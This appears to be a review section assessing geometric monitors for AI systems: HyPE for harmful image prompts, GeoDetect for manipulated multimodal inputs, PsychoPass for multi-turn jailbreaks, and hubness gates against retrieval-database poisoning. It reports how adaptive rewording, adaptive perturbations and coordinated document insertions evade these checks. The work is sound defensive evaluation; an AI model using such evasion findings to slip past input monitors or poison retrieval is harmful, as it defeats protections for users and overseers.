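In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested their monitor, HyPE, under stronger conditions. HyPE screens prompts for systems that generate or retrieve images. Its encoder places texts on a curved surface called a hyperboloid. HyPE measures the distance along that surface from a fixed centre to a prompt's embedding, and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a radius R.

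This rule is equivalent to a threshold on vector length. Each embedding has a first coordinate x₀, and its other coordinates form a vector of length r. All embeddings satisfy x₀² = r² + 1/K, where K sets the curvature of the surface. The distance from the centre is then

d = arcsinh(√K·r)/√K,

which depends only on r. With K = 1 and R = 2, for example, HyPE flags a prompt when r is greater than sinh(2) = 3.63. An ordinary length threshold on the same coordinates would make exactly the same decisions, so the hyperbolic geometry can matter only through the way it shaped the encoder's training.

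HyPE learns R from safe prompts by minimising ½R² + (1/nν) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R), where n is the number of prompts and dᵢ is each prompt's distance from the centre. At the minimum, the share of safe training prompts outside the boundary is νR, so the constant ν controls false alarms. Kadadekar proved that safe examples alone can't reveal where harmful texts lie. HyPE avoids this problem because its encoder was already trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples. Maljkovic and colleagues also chose ν using validation data that contained harmful prompts.

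HyPE caught 98% of the harmful prompts in ViSU, a collection of matched safe and harmful prompts, and 67% of those in a fixed set of altered versions. Maljkovic and colleagues then ran an adaptive test in which the tester could query each monitor while rewording the prompts. HyPE caught 67% of the harmful prompts under moderate rewording and 58% under stronger rewording. A competing classifier caught almost as many, 65% and 57%. However, if safe and harmful prompts were equally common, its precision implies that it also flagged about 35% of safe prompts, compared with about 2% for HyPE. The other three monitors caught none of the reworded harmful prompts.

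In the most demanding test, the tester knew HyPE's encoder and decision boundary, and balanced evading HyPE against keeping a prompt close to its original meaning. HyPE's recall was 0.99 with no weight on evasion, and fell to 0.80 at a weight of 0.3, 0.35 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 1. The implied false positive rate stayed at about 2%.

Maljkovic and colleagues argue that prompts evade HyPE only by losing most of their harmful meaning. If so, many of the missed prompts shouldn't count as evasion, because they no longer serve the adversary's purpose. But their evidence is a sample of prompts and images, and they did not measure harm across all 1,000 prompts. The true evasion rate is therefore below the 88% that HyPE missed, but the test doesn't show how far below.

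Of the three encoders compared, HyPE's had the highest silhouette score, a measure of class separability, but it was only 0.08, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for the other two. HyPE can still reach a recall of 0.98 because it uses only an embedding's length, while the silhouette score uses distances over the whole space. Without evasion tests on the other two encoders, we can't tell from the silhouette scores whether separability predicts robustness.

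The comparison on unaltered prompts also doesn't show whether the hyperbolic encoder is better, because the paper's scores for a similar monitor on CLIP, an ordinary encoder, are inconsistent. The reported precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.96 would give an F1 score of 0.15, but the paper reports 0.66, which would require a precision of about 0.50 at the same recall.

### GeoDetect

HyPE is designed to detect harmful prompts, whereas *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect manipulated inputs to models that represent images and text together. Most of the manipulated inputs it targets are slightly altered images, so the results are not direct evidence about monitors of harmful text.

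One version of GeoDetect compares an input's embedding with a batch of up to 128 clean embeddings, averages the distances to the ten nearest, and flags the input if that average is too high. Another version estimates the local intrinsic dimension, or LID, from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest clean embeddings:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rⱼ/rₖ)],

where rₖ is the largest of these distances. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The value is high when an embedding is almost equally far from all its neighbours, which can happen when it lies away from the clean data. The detector computes LID at several layers and combines the values with a logistic regression trained on clean and manipulated examples.

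The method assumes that clean embeddings vary mainly along a few directions and that manipulation moves them in other directions. Tests on CLIP support this. Manipulated embeddings had more of their length in directions in which clean embeddings barely vary, and reconstructing them from the clean data's top ten principal components left larger errors. Models of this kind also had a lower effective rank than an ordinary image classifier. This shows that the models are anisotropic, but it does not show that a lower effective rank makes manipulation easier to detect.

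The theory is less convincing. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive the manipulated embedding as z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where Σ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings and λ is a positive constant. In principal component coordinates, this multiplies each coordinate by λ/(v + λ), where v is the variance in that direction. Every factor is below 1, so the embedding gets shorter. If the clean embeddings are centred on the origin, shortening the embedding moves it closer to them on average, but the method has to move it further away. The formula can do that if the mean of the clean embeddings lies far from the origin. The argument therefore depends on the embeddings sharing a common direction, but its stated anisotropy assumption covers only uneven variance.

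Detection was nearly perfect in most fixed tests on CLIP but fell sharply in adaptive ones. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing manipulated from clean images for two versions of CLIP (one with a convolutional network and one with a Transformer) on two image collections.

| CLIP version and collection | Neighbour distance, fixed | Neighbour distance, adaptive | LID, fixed | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
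| Convolutional, Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Convolutional, COCO | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Transformer, Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Transformer, COCO | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The adaptive tester knew the model, the type of detector and how its threshold was set, but not which clean embeddings the detector would use for comparison. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust. That conclusion may be fair for LID on COCO, but not for neighbour distance, where an AUC of 0.32 means that manipulated images usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones.

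Some adaptive results also understate the risk. On ALBEF, a model that merges image and text representations, the AUC of LID for one type of manipulation on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 in the fixed test to 0.90 in the adaptive test. An adversary who knows the detector could still use the original manipulation, so 0.74 is the relevant figure.

### PsychoPass and the number of turns

Geometric detectors can also appear to work because geometry is correlated with something simpler. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) studied multi-turn attacks on chatbots, where a turn is a user's message and the model's answer. They embedded every message and treated each conversation as a path through the embedding space. From each path they computed features such as its total length, the distance between its ends and the timing of unusual movements. Classifiers used these features to predict whether the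 attack would succeed.

The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991 on 7,525 conversations, mainly because their features reflected the number of turns in each one. Each attack was set to stop as soon as it succeeded, or after eight turns without success. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while every failed one used all eight. Leaving the number of turns out of the features made no difference, because a conversation's path gets longer with every message, so its length still reflects the number of turns.

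To remove the length confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and used only the first six turns of each. The AUC fell from 0.991 to between 0.65 and 0.70. If the scores are normally distributed and length is independent of the other features within each class, the AUC is Φ(√((a² + b²)/2)), where a is the separation due to length and b is the separation due to shape. An AUC of 0.991 requires a² + b² = 11.2, and an AUC of 0.70 from shape alone requires b² = 0.55, so length accounts for 95% of the squared separation.

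Even the remaining signal is hard to interpret as an early warning, because some attacks succeeded on the sixth turn, and for those the classifier's input included the successful answer. Using only the first two turns avoids this problem, but the AUC was 0.61, only modestly above chance.

All the conversations were attacks, so the test measured whether the classifiers could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, not whether they could tell attacks from ordinary conversations. The choice of embedding space mattered little. With the same linear classifier, the AUC was 0.70 for vectors based on word counts and 0.67 for vectors from an encoder with eight billion parameters. Ozmen and Majumdar did not test an adversary who tries to make the path look harmless.

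### Hubness gates for vector databases

Hubness can also serve as a warning sign. In a retrieval system, a document that is among the nearest neighbours of many queries can influence many answers, so an adversary may try to insert one. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe a gate that checks each document before it enters the database. The gate protects retrieval and does not judge whether a text is harmful. It works as follows:

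1. Choose a set of sentinel queries to represent what users search for. The main test used 5,571.
2. For each sentinel query qⱼ, record its cosine similarity τⱼ with the tenth-closest document in the database.
3. For a new document d, calculate the share of sentinels for which cos(d, qⱼ) exceeds τⱼ. This is the share of queries whose top ten results the document would enter.
4. Hold the document for review if that share reaches a threshold θ, set so that the gate flags 1% of a separate sample of ordinary documents.

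In the main test θ was 0.0007, so the gate held a document if it would enter the top ten for about four or more sentinels. The gate caught every manipulated hub in the main setting, and at least 92.5% of the hubs that were designed to attract fewer unrelated queries and still worked. When manipulated hubs were made of actual text, which meant their vectors could not be placed freely, it caught an average of 91% over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%. It flagged about 1% of general reference passages and random documents. The check adds about 3% to the time needed to store a document.

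Most false alarms were on documents that users are likely to need. The gate flagged 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% of documents retrieved most often. These flagged hubs make up 0.86% of the database. Since the gate flagged 1.2% of random documents, the hubs account for about 70% of all false alarms. The gate does not distinguish natural hubs from manipulated ones, so someone has to check where a flagged document came from.

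Anisotropy helps to explain why one threshold for the whole database was enough. When queries on every topic lie in roughly the same direction, a document that is close to many queries on one topic is usually close to many others too. A more complex gate with a separate test for each topic brought no reliable improvement. The simple gate caught every hub aimed at a particular topic with four of the five encoders, but only 58% with e5-large, the most anisotropic. Anisotropy alone is unlikely to explain this failure, because the gate caught every such hub with the next most anisotropic encoder, which scored 0.952 for anisotropy compared with 0.961 for e5-large.

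### Coordinated insertions

The gate succeeded in fixed tests of single documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, August 2026) tested it against an adversary who knows the gate and inserts several documents together. Ten documents that each passed the gate took an average of 9.96 of the top ten results for a chosen query. Adding two checks on groups of documents reduced this to 4.5, and stricter thresholds didn't help at any false positive rate up to 10%.

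They then trained a classifier on all the information available when documents enter the database, including the similarities within each group, the spread of its variance and its position relative to the sentinels. The classifier separated the coordinated groups from batches of real documents perfectly (AUC 1.00), but it relied on the groups' location in parts of the space that the sentinels covered poorly. When the harmless batches lay there too, the AUC fell to 0.46. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of the coordinated groups and flagged 3.8% of the harmless batches in the same locations.

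The explanation again involves anisotropy. An honest upload on a niche topic and a coordinated group can both be sets of similar documents pointing in a direction that few sentinels share. A theorem turns this into a limit. For any rule that sees only the new documents and the sentinels,

(share of attacks flagged) − (share of honest batches flagged) ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If TV is 0.03, a gate that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 4% of attacks.

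The theorem is sound, but the experiment doesn't prove that TV is small, because a classifier can only show that TV is at least a certain size, and one that fails may be too weak. The honest batches in the decisive comparison were also artificial. Pathak and Sharma took the arrangement of real documents on a topic and moved it to the locations that attacks use. The paper does not measure how common real uploads of that kind are. If they are common, no gate at entry can block the attacks without also blocking many honest uploads.

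Pathak and Sharma also repeated the test on five encoders, which gives one of the few direct comparisons between anisotropy and the outcome of an adaptive test. The table shows how many of the top ten results were coordinated documents despite all the checks.

| Encoder | Average cosine of queries | Single documents admitted | Results taken, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.06 | 61% | 8.3 |
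| BGE-base | 0.36 | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.42 | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 0.72 | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.74 | 9% | 9.3 |

Average cosine did not clearly predict the outcome, although Li and colleagues had found that it correlated with manipulation across seven retrievers. The rank correlation here is 0.4, which means little with only five encoders. The details of the test mattered more than the choice of encoder. BGE-large lost 8.8 results in this comparison but 4.5 in the main test, which used different sentinels and thresholds, while the five encoders differed by at most 1.7. E5-large admitted by far the fewest single documents aimed at one query but lost the most results to coordinated groups, so resisting one kind of manipulation did not mean resisting the other.

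A detector that waits until users search the database has more information. Pathak and Sharma built one that flags a group of recently added documents if almost no other queries retrieve them, since several different queries normally retrieve an honest upload. It caught all 300 coordinated groups at a false positive rate of 1%. The test was fixed, however, and they expect the detector to do worse when the targeted query is popular or the adversary adapts to it.
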